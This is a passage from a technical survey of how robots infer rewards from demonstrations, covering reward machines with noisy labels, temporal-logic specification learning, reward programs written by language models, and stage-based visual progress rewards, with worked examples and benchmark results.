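The test shows that the approach can work on an arm, but it used more data than any human demonstrator could provide. By comparison, SMIRL used 16 trajectories on a similar arm. With 25 actions and α = 0.001, the formula above requires at least 50 visits to the same cell after each of the two histories, even if the expert's choices after them never overlap. If they overlap by half, it requires 200. Smaller cells make these counts harder to reach, since halving the width of every cell creates 16 times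 as many cells and leaves each with about a sixteenth of the visits. The theoretical guarantee is also impractical, because for three nodes it requires histories of about 157 million steps.

Larger cells cause a different error. Suppose an expert with no memory is aiming for 0.5, and the observer treats everything from 0.45 to 0.55 as one cell. The expert enters the cell from the red side at 0.46 and moves right, or from the blue side at 0.54 and moves left. An observer who sees only the cell will find that the action depends on which target the expert touched last, and will add a node that the task does not need. Shehab and colleagues avoided this by having the simulated expert choose its action as if it were at the centre of its cell, which a person guiding an arm would not do.

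### Inferring the labels as well

The April 2026 method by Shehab and colleagues infers the labels along with the machine by giving the solver additional unknowns that assign a label to each state. The same bound of |S| × u_max² applies. The observer can recover the labels only up to renaming, so the patrol task has 36 equivalent solutions instead of six.

The version that queries only some histories first solves the problem using short ones, which leaves many candidate machines. It then samples some of these candidates and searches for pairs of slightly longer histories that half of the sample sends to the same node and the other half sends to different nodes. If the expert acts differently after the two histories in a pair, the algorithm can discard the candidates that send both to the same node. It repeats this with longer histories until the remaining candidates differ only in how their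 nodes are named.

One test of the algorithm used a warehouse task in which a robot goes back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Histories of length 3 left more than 150,000 candidate machines. With 250 questions per round and samples of 100 candidates, the algorithm found the right machine in all 15 trials by history length 12. Randomly chosen questions produced no useful constraints even by length 20.

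For a robot arm, each question would mean taking the demonstrator through a specified sequence of states and recording what they do next, repeated enough times to estimate probabilities. The stopping rule is also a problem if the true machine has nodes with identical behaviour, as in the block-stacking task. Several machines may then continue to fit however many questions are asked, so Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping once all the candidates are policy-equivalent.

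### Labels that are sometimes wrong

All this work on expert behaviour assumes that any labels the observer has are correct. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study unreliable labels, but in an easier setting. In their method, Prob-IRM, a learner explores for itself instead of watching an expert, and finds out with certainty whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished.

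| Work | Labels | Behaviour observed | Information about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues (2025) | Exact | Expert's action probabilities after label histories, or demonstrations | None |
| Shehab and colleagues (2026) | None | Expert's action probabilities after state histories | None |
| Parac and colleagues (2026) | A probability for each proposition | The learner's own attempts | Success, failure or unfinished |

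Prob-IRM replaces the current node with a probability for each node. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee, coffee machines occupy 2 of 108 cells, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. Because coffee is rare, when the sensor detects coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there. The learner therefore gives a probability of about 65% to the "has coffee" node and 35% to the starting node, and its policy takes both numbers as input.

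To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten possible label sequences from the probabilities recorded in each attempt. It gives more weight to sequences that come up often, then searches for a machine that is small but keeps the total weight of misclassified sequences low. The learned machine can therefore misclassify an unlikely sequence.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in a simulated world with continuous positions and velocities, where the learner had to touch moving coloured balls in order. The sensor for the first colour was noisy. Prob-IRM learned all three tasks even when a signal from that sensor was right only 80% of the time. An earlier method that treated every sensor reading as correct did much worse with noise. On an office grid, also at 80%, Prob-IRM handled three locations in sequence but began to fail at four and got much worse at five, because attempts with no label errors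 became rare.

Treating a label as true when its probability passes a threshold proved fragile. At 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 worked, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every signal and left nothing to learn from. Prob-IRM's own update also has a weakness, because it treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If the robot stands still for two more steps and gets the same coffee signal each time, the probability of coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their tests. An arm that hovers near the edge of a target could be more vulnerable, since it may produce dozens of nearly identical readings.

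Even perfect labels would not reveal a sub-goal that the environment enforces. If the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns a reward machine that includes only the office. That reward machine would fail in a building with a second entrance that lets the robot bypass the coffee machine.

On a continuous arm, a label also depends on the chosen boundary of a target. Suppose the expert counts red as touched within 0.03 of its centre, but the observer's labelling function requires 0.02. An expert who turns back at 0.225 has touched red by its own standard, but the observer records "none". If this happens in one demonstration in ten, it has little effect, because the history "none" still clashes with the ones that include red. With repeated labels ignored, only one in eleven of the moves from 0.5 recorded after "none" goes right. If the expert turns back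 at 0.225 every time, red appears in no history. The moves from 0.5 then split evenly between left and right after the same history, so no histories clash and the solver returns a machine with a single node.

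## Inferring the reward as a logical formula or a program

A reader has to trace the transitions of a seven-node automaton one by one to learn what it rewards. A logical formula can describe the same task in one line, and each part of the formula has its own meaning. A designer can read one part, negate it, or join it to another formula with "and", and the rules of logic determine what the result means. Sums of rewards lack this property. If one reward favours reaching a goal and another penalises touching lava, an agent that maximises their sum may still cross the lava if the reward for the goal is large enough.

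### Eventually, always and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The time operators apply to a sequence of labels, such as the one from the red-then-blue path: none, none, red, none, none, none, blue.

| Operator | Reading | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the following step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step |
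| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

The red-then-blue task becomes F(red ∧ F blue), which means that the fingertip touches red at some step and touches blue at that step or later. Under this formula, the fingertip may also touch blue before red. To forbid that, the designer can write (¬blue U red) ∧ F blue. The recorded path satisfies both formulas, so an observer cannot tell from it which one the expert had in mind.

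The same logic can express alternatives and conditions. F((red ∨ green) ∧ F blue) requires touching either the red or the green ball and then the blue one, and G(cancel → F red) requires touching red after any cancel signal.

Standard software translates an LTL formula into an automaton, so a formula can serve as a compact description of a reward machine. Some reward machines have no equivalent LTL formula, such as the two-node machine that checks whether red appears in an even number of steps. A formula is also only true or false, so a task that gives a reward of 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak needs two formulas and a weight for each.

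### A score for continuous signals

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces labels with inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0. It also allows time limits, so F with the subscript [0, 30] means "within 30 steps". Each formula has a *robustness score*, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) gives the usual rules for computing it. The score of an inequality is f(x). "And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over the steps it covers, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

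On the line, let "red" mean 0.03 − |x − 0.2| ≥ 0 and "blue" mean 0.03 − |x − 0.8| ≥ 0. The table gives the score of F(red ∧ F blue) for a slightly imprecise run.

| Position | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| blue | −0.27 | −0.42 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| F blue | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
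| red ∧ F blue | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Score if the run ended here | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

The outer "eventually" takes the largest value in the row for red ∧ F blue, which is 0.01. The run therefore satisfies the formula, and would still satisfy it if every position shifted by up to 0.01. A run that goes straight from 0.5 to 0.8 scores −0.27.

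### Why the score makes a poor reward

In the last row of the table, the fingertip moves to red, completing half the task, but the score does not change. This is because the minimum depends only on the worse of its two parts, and by the time the fingertip reaches red it has moved away from blue. An agent that learns from this score and stops at red would therefore get no signal that it had done anything useful.

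A score based on a yes-or-no fact doesn't show how close a failed run came to succeeding. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to switch on a light. If the predicate is 1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off, every run that leaves the light off scores −1, whether the arm narrowly misses the switch or moves away from it. They tested two planners that use such scores in a simulated kitchen-like scene with a drawer, a switch and a sliding door. The planners always generated state sequences that reached the goal, but the actions generated with them seldom achieved it.

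One remedy is to keep the formula for people to read and train the robot on an automaton. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, translate STL formulas into reward machines with clocks. In one of their tasks, the Reacher fingertip had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, while staying within safe limits. Agents trained on the reward machine soon satisfied the formula in every run. Agents trained on the robustness score did worse, even with a memory of past positions. The gap widened considerably when the fingertip also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The two groups differed in their kind of memory as well as in the reward, so flat scores may explain only part of the gap. Bozkurt and colleagues supplied the formula, whereas an observer has to infer it.

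### Comparing a formula with chance

Successful demonstrations satisfy a great many formulas, including the trivial formula "true", which every path satisfies. An observer therefore needs some reason to prefer a more demanding one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, measure how much better a formula explains the demonstrations than random action does. For each candidate formula φ, their method has three steps:

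1. Define a reward of θ at the end of the run if the path satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise.
2. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for this reward, and choose θ so that the policy satisfies φ as often as the demonstrators did.
3. Score φ by ln[P(demonstrations | φ) / P(demonstrations | true)]. An agent whose task is "true" gains nothing by any choice, so it acts at random.

Suppose the fingertip on the line starts at 0.5, makes six moves, and stays where it is if it pushes against either end. There are 64 possible sequences of moves. An agent that always succeeds, and is otherwise as random as possible, is equally likely to choose any of the n sequences that satisfy its formula. One successful demonstration therefore gives the formula a score of ln(64/n).

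| Formula | Sequences that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | 64 | 0 |
| F blue | 29 | 0.79 |
| F red ∧ F blue | 2 | 3.47 |
| F(red ∧ F blue) | 1 | 4.16 |

After a single demonstration, the formula with the correct order scores higher than one that ignores order, because an expert who didn't care about the order would have gone to blue first half the time. But a formula that also requires a green target at 0.5 between red and blue gets the same score of 4.16, as does one that spells out the exact path. Only a prior that favours short formulas would rank the correct formula above these two. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good priors essential for avoiding such overfitting but leave open how to set them.

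"Causal" in the title means that the modelled agent cannot know in advance how its moves will turn out. An earlier version of the method lacked this restriction. In one example, the only demonstration is a failed attempt by an agent that slips. The earlier version rated the true task as less likely than no task, while the causal version rated it more than three times as likely as each alternative.

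The main test used an 8 × 8 grid on which the agent sometimes slipped to the left. The agent had ten steps to reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it stepped in water, it had to dry off before charging. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent slipped and didn't have enough time to dry off. The algorithm's input did not identify the failed demonstration.

| Formula | Score |
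|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't charge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, and don't charge while wet | −2 |
| Charge, and avoid lava | 4 |
| Charge | 5 |
| Charge, and don't charge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task scores 12 higher than the next formula, which makes it about 160,000 times as likely if the two were equally likely beforehand. "Avoid lava" scores far below random action on its own, presumably because an agent with no other aim would have wandered more than the demonstrators did. Yet adding it to the other two requirements raises the score by 12, so a search that discarded low-scoring parts early would never find the full formula.

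The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia limit the computation by merging branches that lead to the same outcomes, and building this compressed structure took at most two seconds per formula. The method requires finite sets of states and actions and a known model of the dynamics. They list continuous dynamics as future work.

### Templates, errors and questions

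Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose the candidate formulas themselves. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so many automatic search methods start from a *template*, a formula with blanks. If each blank in F(_ ∧ F _) can be filled with one of four colours, there are 16 possible completions. In STL the blanks can also be numbers, such as the distance that counts as touching, and an algorithm can fit these to data. The template makes the search manageable by excluding all other formulas. For example, no choice of colours in F(_ ∧ F _) produces "red or green, then blue".

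*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) searches for the smallest formula that separates good runs from bad ones when sensors may have misread some labels. It groups each recorded sequence with all sequences that differ from it in at most k true-or-false values. A seven-step sequence with two labels has 14 such values, so for k = 1 its group has 15 members. The formula must classify at least one member of each group correctly, apart from a permitted share of errors. If the sensor missed the expert's touch of red, the group still contains a sequence that includes the touch.

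In tests, this method found formulas closer to the true ones than existing solver-based methods did. However, a tolerance of k = 1 means that a good run that goes straight to blue no longer counts against "red, then blue", since changing one value adds the missing touch of red. The observer also has to know k and have examples of bad runs, which demonstrators rarely provide.

A learner can also ask a person which sequences are acceptable. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the learner lists every formula up to a size limit that is consistent with the answers so far. It then picks two that classify some sequence differently and asks whether that sequence is acceptable. To choose between F red ∧ F blue and F(red ∧ F blue), it could ask about "blue, then red". If no sequence separates two formulas, they are equivalent and the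 learner drops one without asking.

Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. When the learner compared all remaining candidates, it identified every target. After ten initial labelled sequences, it needed 6.2 further answers on average, even though there were up to 5.1 million candidates. Hints in ordinary language cut the number of questions by up to 16%. For a robot that must deliver each object before picking up the next, the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup reduced the total from 20 answers to 16.

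Asking a teacher questions can reveal requirements that can't be seen in behaviour, such as having to visit the green target that lies on the way from red to blue. The teacher can reject the sequence "red, blue", even though a fingertip moving along the line could never produce it without passing through green. But this method no longer relies on demonstrations alone, and a person judging robot runs will make mistakes that the simulated teacher did not.

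### From a video to formulas with fitted numbers

Atasever and colleagues' system, Video2STL, uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose the formulas. The input is a video of a person doing the task once, together with a set of successful runs by the robot. The system works in five steps:

1. The model watches the video and lists events in a fixed vocabulary, such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal", together with their order.
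2. In a second query, the model turns this list into several formulas, leaving every distance and time limit blank.
3. An algorithm fills the blanks from 70% of the robot's successful runs. For an upper limit on an error, it typically takes the 95th percentile of the values in those runs.
4. The system tests each formula on the other 30% and keeps it if the 10th percentile of its robustness scores is at least zero.
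5. The remaining formulas become a reward for training a new policy.

Step 5 avoids some of the flatness described above. Formulas that cover a short time give a continuous reward, based on their robustness over the last few moments. One long formula becomes an ordered list of K stages, and the robot receives a reward of 1/K the first time it completes each stage in order. For pushing a cube, the stages are moving towards the goal, being at the goal and lying still.

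The system also replaces the minimum with a smoother weighted average, which can make a false formula appear true. For example, margins of −0.01 and 0.05 can have a weighted average of about 0.01. Atasever and colleagues prevent this by averaging only the negative margins whenever there are any.

They tested the rewards on four simulated manipulation tasks and compared them with the simulator's hand-designed rewards and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code from a description. The table gives the percentage of runs that met the simulator's own success condition, averaged over the tasks.

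| Reward | At some point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Video2STL | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Hand-designed | 81.5 | 59.5 |
| Text2Reward | 65.0 | 42.3 |

The averages conceal Video2STL's failure in the task of standing a peg upright. It succeeded at some point in 59% of runs but at the end in only 5%, compared with 98% and 47% for the hand-designed reward. Its formulas required the robot to let go of the peg, which the simulator's test does not. The fitted threshold for "upright" allowed a tilt of 15.9°, but the peg falls over at 11.8°. The formula's structure was reasonable, but this threshold was wrong. Because the threshold was named in the formula, Atasever and colleagues could find the fault, which would have been much harder in a neural reward.

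In a second domain, three models wrote formulas for a four-legged robot from a video of a dog on a treadmill. Policies trained with the formulas from GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.8 kept to every commanded speed from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. With the hand-designed reward, the robot failed almost completely at 2.0 and above. Text2Reward's policies also succeeded at every speed and used less energy at low speeds. The Video2STL rewards retained hand-set terms for following the commanded speed, so their success cannot be attributed to the formulas alone.

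Gemini 3.1's six formulas all passed the filter, yet the resulting policy never kept to the commanded speed at 1.9 metres per second or above. Its numerical settings differed from the others', which may be part of the reason. More generally, the filter is weak because it checks only that successful runs satisfy a formula, so even the formula "true", which every run satisfies, would pass. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's comparison with chance is meant to catch such weak formulas, and Video2STL has no equivalent.

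The permitted grammar has no "or" and no "until", so the system could not learn "red or green, then blue" from any video. It rejected one of Qwen's formulas for containing an "or".

### Rewards written as code

A program can express anything a formula can, as well as arithmetic, loops and stored variables. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program. The model receives expert trajectories and trajectories of random behaviour, without a description of the task, and GRACE then improves its programs by evolutionary search:

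1. Choose a program from the current population, favouring those with higher fitness. Fitness is the classification objective from AIRL, which is high when a program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others.
2. Show the language model the program's code, along with states it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and ask for a corrected version.
3. Keep the fittest programs and repeat, for up to 100 rounds.
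4. Train a policy on the best program. Its trajectories can then join the negative examples for another search.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three domains: BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks; the clock app on a simulated Android phone; and four locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Only the locomotion tasks involve continuous control. The table gives average returns under the true reward.

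| Training signal | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2212 | 2675 | 6239 | 6455 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2143 | 2072 | 5707 | 5809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2106 | 2229 | 6085 | 5921 |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2056 | 1982 | 5521 | 6521 |
| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2028 | 2108 | 4308 | 6512 |

GRACE did about as well as the adversarial methods on Hopper and Walker, better on Ant and worse on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the model. All four tasks have a single goal, so these results don't show whether GRACE can recover a reward with a sequence of goals or a choice between goals in continuous control.

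The gridworld tests do include tasks with parts. On all 20 levels, GRACE with eight demonstrations per task matched or beat GAIL with 2,000, although neither ever solved a task of moving two balls into each other's rooms. On a task of opening two doors in order, GRACE often wrote a program that ignored the order. This is probably partly because Sapora and colleagues treated only the last state of each BabyAI demonstration as a positive example, and both doors are open at the end whichever was opened first. They note that a negative example with the wrong order fixes the error, but an observer has to suspect the error before supplying one.

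A program could easily represent the order, because GRACE's rewards can store variables during an episode. A stored flag would serve the same purpose as a node in a reward machine, and the policy would also need the flag as an input.

### Readable and still wrong

Readable code doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the reward, as the program that GRACE produced for Hopper shows. One comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first two state variables, because the expert's values are usually negative, but the code does the opposite. For example, the first variable contributes −0.25 to the reward when it is −0.1, and −0.2 when it is 0.1. The code also doesn't identify what any variable measures. It lists statistical differences between the expert and the learner, which may have little to do with what the expert wants.

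Formulas depend even more on the meaning of their terms. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, Fahim and colleagues, and Roy and Huang all start from predefined propositions. Video2STL fits the thresholds but not the list of predicates, though it asks the model to report any important concept missing from the vocabulary. Zoellner and colleagues assume a fixed vocabulary and a known labelling function, and leave learning these from images and language to future work. GRACE can invent its own predicates if the state already contains suitable variables, such as an object's colour and position. Raw camera images don't provide such variables, so Sapora and colleagues suggest letting GRACE's programs call trained image recognisers.

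## Learning stage-by-stage rewards from robot video

Several robotics groups learn rewards from camera images without writing formulas or programs. They divide demonstration videos into stages, such as grabbing a drawer handle and pulling it. They then train a network to estimate from recent images which stage the robot is in and how far it has progressed through that stage, and compute the reward from those two estimates.

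### A reward chosen in advance

This approach keeps the sub-goals but is not strictly IRL, which infers the reward from the expert's behaviour. Here the designer defines reward in advance as progress through a list of stages, and the network only learns to measure that progress. Training is ordinary supervised learning. It doesn't involve solving for a policy, and the videos don't need to come with a record of the expert's actions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), who introduced *SARM*, a reward model for tasks such as folding T-shirts, argue that IRL scales badly to long tasks because its rewards are ambiguous and it handles partly hidden states poorly. Stage labels remove the ambiguity only because the designer has already chosen what to reward.

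A typical reward of this type is (k + p)/K, where k is the number of finished stages, p is the finished fraction of the current stage, and K is the total number of stages. The red-then-blue line has two stages, so K is 2. When the fingertip is at 0.35 on the way to red, it has made one of the two moves to red, so the reward is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. When it is at 0.35 on the way back, it has made one of the four moves to blue, so the reward is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The reward can differ at the same position because the stage number serves as the memory bit.

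The expert's behaviour need not be optimal under such a reward. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the robot's estimated progress at every step, with γ = 0.99, and ends the episode when the task succeeds. A robot that waits at a progress of 0.9 can collect a discounted reward of about 89 over a 500-step episode, whereas one that finishes at the next step collects at most 1. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour waiting. In IRL this would count against the reward, since the expert finished the task. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards only the change in progress, so waiting earns nothing.

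### REDS: the stage number as the reference reward

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called REDS. Each subtask has a short text description. A program or a human annotator labels each frame of a demonstration with the number of the current subtask, and REDS treats that number as the true reward.

The network takes the last four frames and the text of a subtask and outputs a reward. It is trained with three objectives. The first makes the reward agree with the subtask number, as measured by the EPIC distance explained below. The second requires later frames of an expert demonstration to score higher than earlier ones, which gives the robot some guidance within a subtask. The third, a contrastive objective, moves the network's representation of a video clip towards the text of its own subtask and away from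 the texts of the others. When a robot later practises without labels, REDS picks the subtask whose text best matches the recent images and computes the reward for that subtask.

### The EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two rewards without training a policy on either. This helps because a trained policy can do badly when the reward is wrong or when the training was inadequate, and its score does not show which.

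EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average E is over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the average contains the same term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, the move from A to C earned 0 under the true reward and 9 under the shaped one. If both rewards are functions of the state and the next state, and the states are drawn uniformly, C(R) assigns 0.6 to this move in both cases and −0.3 to the move from A to B.

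The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), as in the test of CoMI-IRL's rewards. It is 0 when the rewards differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 when they are opposite.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between the true reward and another reward limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the other one, even under new dynamics, provided the transitions chosen for the comparison include those that the optimal policies make. However, *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC does not limit this loss as a share of the reward available. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also averages over transitions that are impossible in the training environment, where a learned reward can be inaccurate.

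In REDS, the first step has almost no effect. The reward depends only on the images, and Kim and colleagues show that for such rewards the formula just subtracts the average, which doesn't affect a correlation. Minimising the EPIC distance therefore amounts to maximising the reward's correlation with the subtask number. Any resulting guarantee is about reward as measured by that number, which may not be what the expert wanted.

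### REDS in simulation and on a real arm

Kim and colleagues tested REDS on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, with 50 scripted demonstrations per task. Agents generally learned faster with REDS than with four other learned rewards. On some tasks, including opening a drawer, they also did better with REDS than with the benchmark's hand-designed reward.

In FurnitureBench, a real robot arm had to attach a leg to a tabletop, a job that REDS divides into six subtasks. The policies first trained on 300 recorded demonstrations and then practised for 150 episodes. With REDS, practice raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. With VIPER, which rewards images that a video-prediction model considers likely, it rose from 1.10 to 1.25. DrS trains a separate discriminator for each subtask and needed a person to identify the current subtask,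 but its average rose only from 1.05 to 1.10. Even with REDS, the arm usually stopped before the fourth subtask, inserting the leg.

Kim and colleagues trained REDS on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer. They then used it, with new text but no further training, to teach agents to close a door and a window. These agents did as well as or better than agents whose reward model had trained on the target task. In another simulated test, they successfully trained a Sawyer arm with a reward learned from videos of a Panda arm taking an umbrella out of a stand. Both tests used a finished reward to train new policies, though the new tasks and arm were similar to the old ones.

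On four Meta-World tasks, the EPIC distance between REDS's rewards and the hand-designed ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for the rival methods. A distance of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.56, so a reward can be useful for training without closely matching the reference. The distance was 0.07 on the furniture task, but the reference there was the subtask number that REDS had learned to match.

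Replacing the EPIC objective with plain regression onto the subtask number lowered performance on two Meta-World tasks, as did removing the subtask text or the objective for progress within a subtask. Chen and colleagues, who developed SARM, still found REDS's rewards too step-like. On held-out demonstrations, REDS's mean squared error in estimating progress was 0.036, compared with 0.009 for SARM.

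### STDR: stages from unlabelled video

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for an annotator by using a vision-language model to mark where the stages begin and end in each expert video. Their method, STDR, sets K to a typical number of stages across several videos. It then trains two networks on these labels, one to identify the stage k from a window of recent frames and the other to estimate progress p within that stage. The reward is k/K + p/K, or 1 once the task succeeds, so training also needs a success signal from the simulator.

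The tests covered 14 simulated tasks in Meta-World, ManiSkill and Franka Kitchen, with 30 demonstrations each. STDR did better on all 14 than VIP and LIV, two rewards based on how closely an image resembles a goal. The table gives success rates for the three ManiSkill tasks. Diffusion Policy copies the demonstrations without using a reward.

| Method | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
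|---|---|---|---|
| STDR | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-designed reward | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 12.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| LIV | 5.1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| VIP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success signal only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

In ablations on two Meta-World tasks, agents rewarded only for reaching new stages learned late and erratically. Agents rewarded for overall progress, without stages, ended with a lower success rate. The reward has to guide the robot between sub-goals, which SMIRL's label-based reward did not do.

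Yang and colleagues also recorded videos of a real Franka arm and scored them with STDR, VIP and LIV. STDR's reward rose steadily in successful runs and stayed low in failed ones, such as when the arm dropped an object, while VIP and LIV kept rewarding the failures. They did not train a policy on the real arm, so the results are little evidence of how reliable the reward would be when a robot is actively maximising it.

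### SARM2: a vocabulary of actions shared between tasks

STDR needs a new set of stages for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) instead uses 21 *action primitives* that recur across tasks, such as "pick/grab", "fold/flatten" and "insert", plus a class for everything else. One network identifies the current primitive from the robot's joint positions and about six seconds of video from three cameras. A second network, which contains ten small expert networks, estimates progress. The primitive determines which of eight gates is used, and that gate selects two experts to produce the estimate.

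The stage therefore affects how SARM2 computes the reward but is not a term in it. The target is −(T − t)/T, or minus the share of a demonstration's T steps that remain at step t. Chen and colleagues found this easier to adapt to runs of varying length. But if one person takes much longer than another to flatten a shirt, the same flat shirt gets different targets in the two recordings. The original SARM was built to avoid this problem by giving each stage a fixed share of the total, equal to the stage's average share of the time across all demonstrations.

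On ten real tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, versus 0.036 for ReWiND, a progress model without stages. The error rose to 0.034 without the primitives and to 0.026 with a single gate. SARM2's error was 44% lower than ReWiND's overall and 77% lower on the five more familiar tasks, but the abstract reports an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines.

A robot with two YAM arms then practised folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard. The policies in the last three rows below started from the policy in the second row and went through three rounds of practice with different rewards. Robometer is a general reward model built on a vision-language model and fine-tuned on the same data as SARM2.

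| Training | Shorts laid flat | Shorts crumpled | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| SARM2 reward, demonstrations only | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Practice with success signal only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice with Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice with SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

Crumpled shorts remained difficult partly because SARM2 could not reliably tell whether each attempt had made the cloth flatter.

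### When the network picks the wrong stage

Misidentifying the stage can reward the robot for a step it has not completed. In STDR's picking tasks, the gripper fills so little of the image that the network may move on to the next stage before the robot has grasped the object. Yang and colleagues added a separate check for a stable grasp. Without it, agents often moved an empty gripper to the target.

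REDS identified subtasks with 94% precision in unseen expert demonstrations but only 71% in imperfect ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train an agent on the first version of the reward, label its attempts automatically, and fine-tune REDS on them. If the match between images and text falls below a threshold, the rest of the attempt is labelled as the failed subtask. After fine-tuning, precision on imperfect demonstrations rose to 91%, and agents learned better.

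SARM2 identified the primitive correctly 85% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 98% for folding a T-shirt to 58% for putting away an umbrella. The progress network takes the predicted primitive as an input and also uses it to select a gate, so a wrong prediction can distort its progress estimate but does not automatically add a whole stage to the reward.

Grana does add whole stages, so it trains the progress network to limit the error from selecting the wrong stage. The network should output 1 for a stage that is already finished and 0 for one that has not begun. Suppose a robot has completed six of nine stages and is halfway through inserting a screw, so its progress is 6.5/9. If Grana wrongly selects the next stage, fastening, the progress network should output 0, for a total of 7/9. Carrying over the half-finished insertion would give 7.5/9.

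Stage selection accounts for much of Grana's error. On a ten-stage toy-car assembly it had not trained on, Grana chose the right stage 69% of the time, and its typical error was 1.38 stages. When GPT-6 chose the stages, with 87% accuracy, and Grana estimated only the progress within them, the error fell to 0.49 stages, but GPT-6 took 29 seconds to choose each stage. Dividing the task into stages helped even with mistakes in choosing them. On a model aeroplane, with 15 labelled recordings and no earlier reward training, the error was 0.38 stages with this division and 0.46 when Grana estimated overall progress directly.

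### When the images drift from the demonstrations

A learner soon reaches situations that no expert recorded, and STDR withholds reward there. If recent images look too unfamiliar, it resets the stage to 0. It also shifts its progress estimate towards that of the most similar expert frame as the images become less familiar, and sets the estimate to 0 beyond a threshold. Yang and colleagues report no ablation of these safeguards, which make errors in the reward harder to exploit but could also penalise a good new solution. For example, the damaged ant that learned to crawl on its hind legs under AIRL's reward would look nothing like the expert.

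For SARM2, people label about 100 runs of the weakest policy, which takes two to three hours per task. In some whiteboard runs, the robot held the board by the lower bar of its stand, which no demonstrator had done. The board got cleaner but wobbled, so the annotators gave those segments no reward, and the trained policy stopped holding the board there. This improved the robot's performance, but the preference came from the annotators, not the demonstrations.

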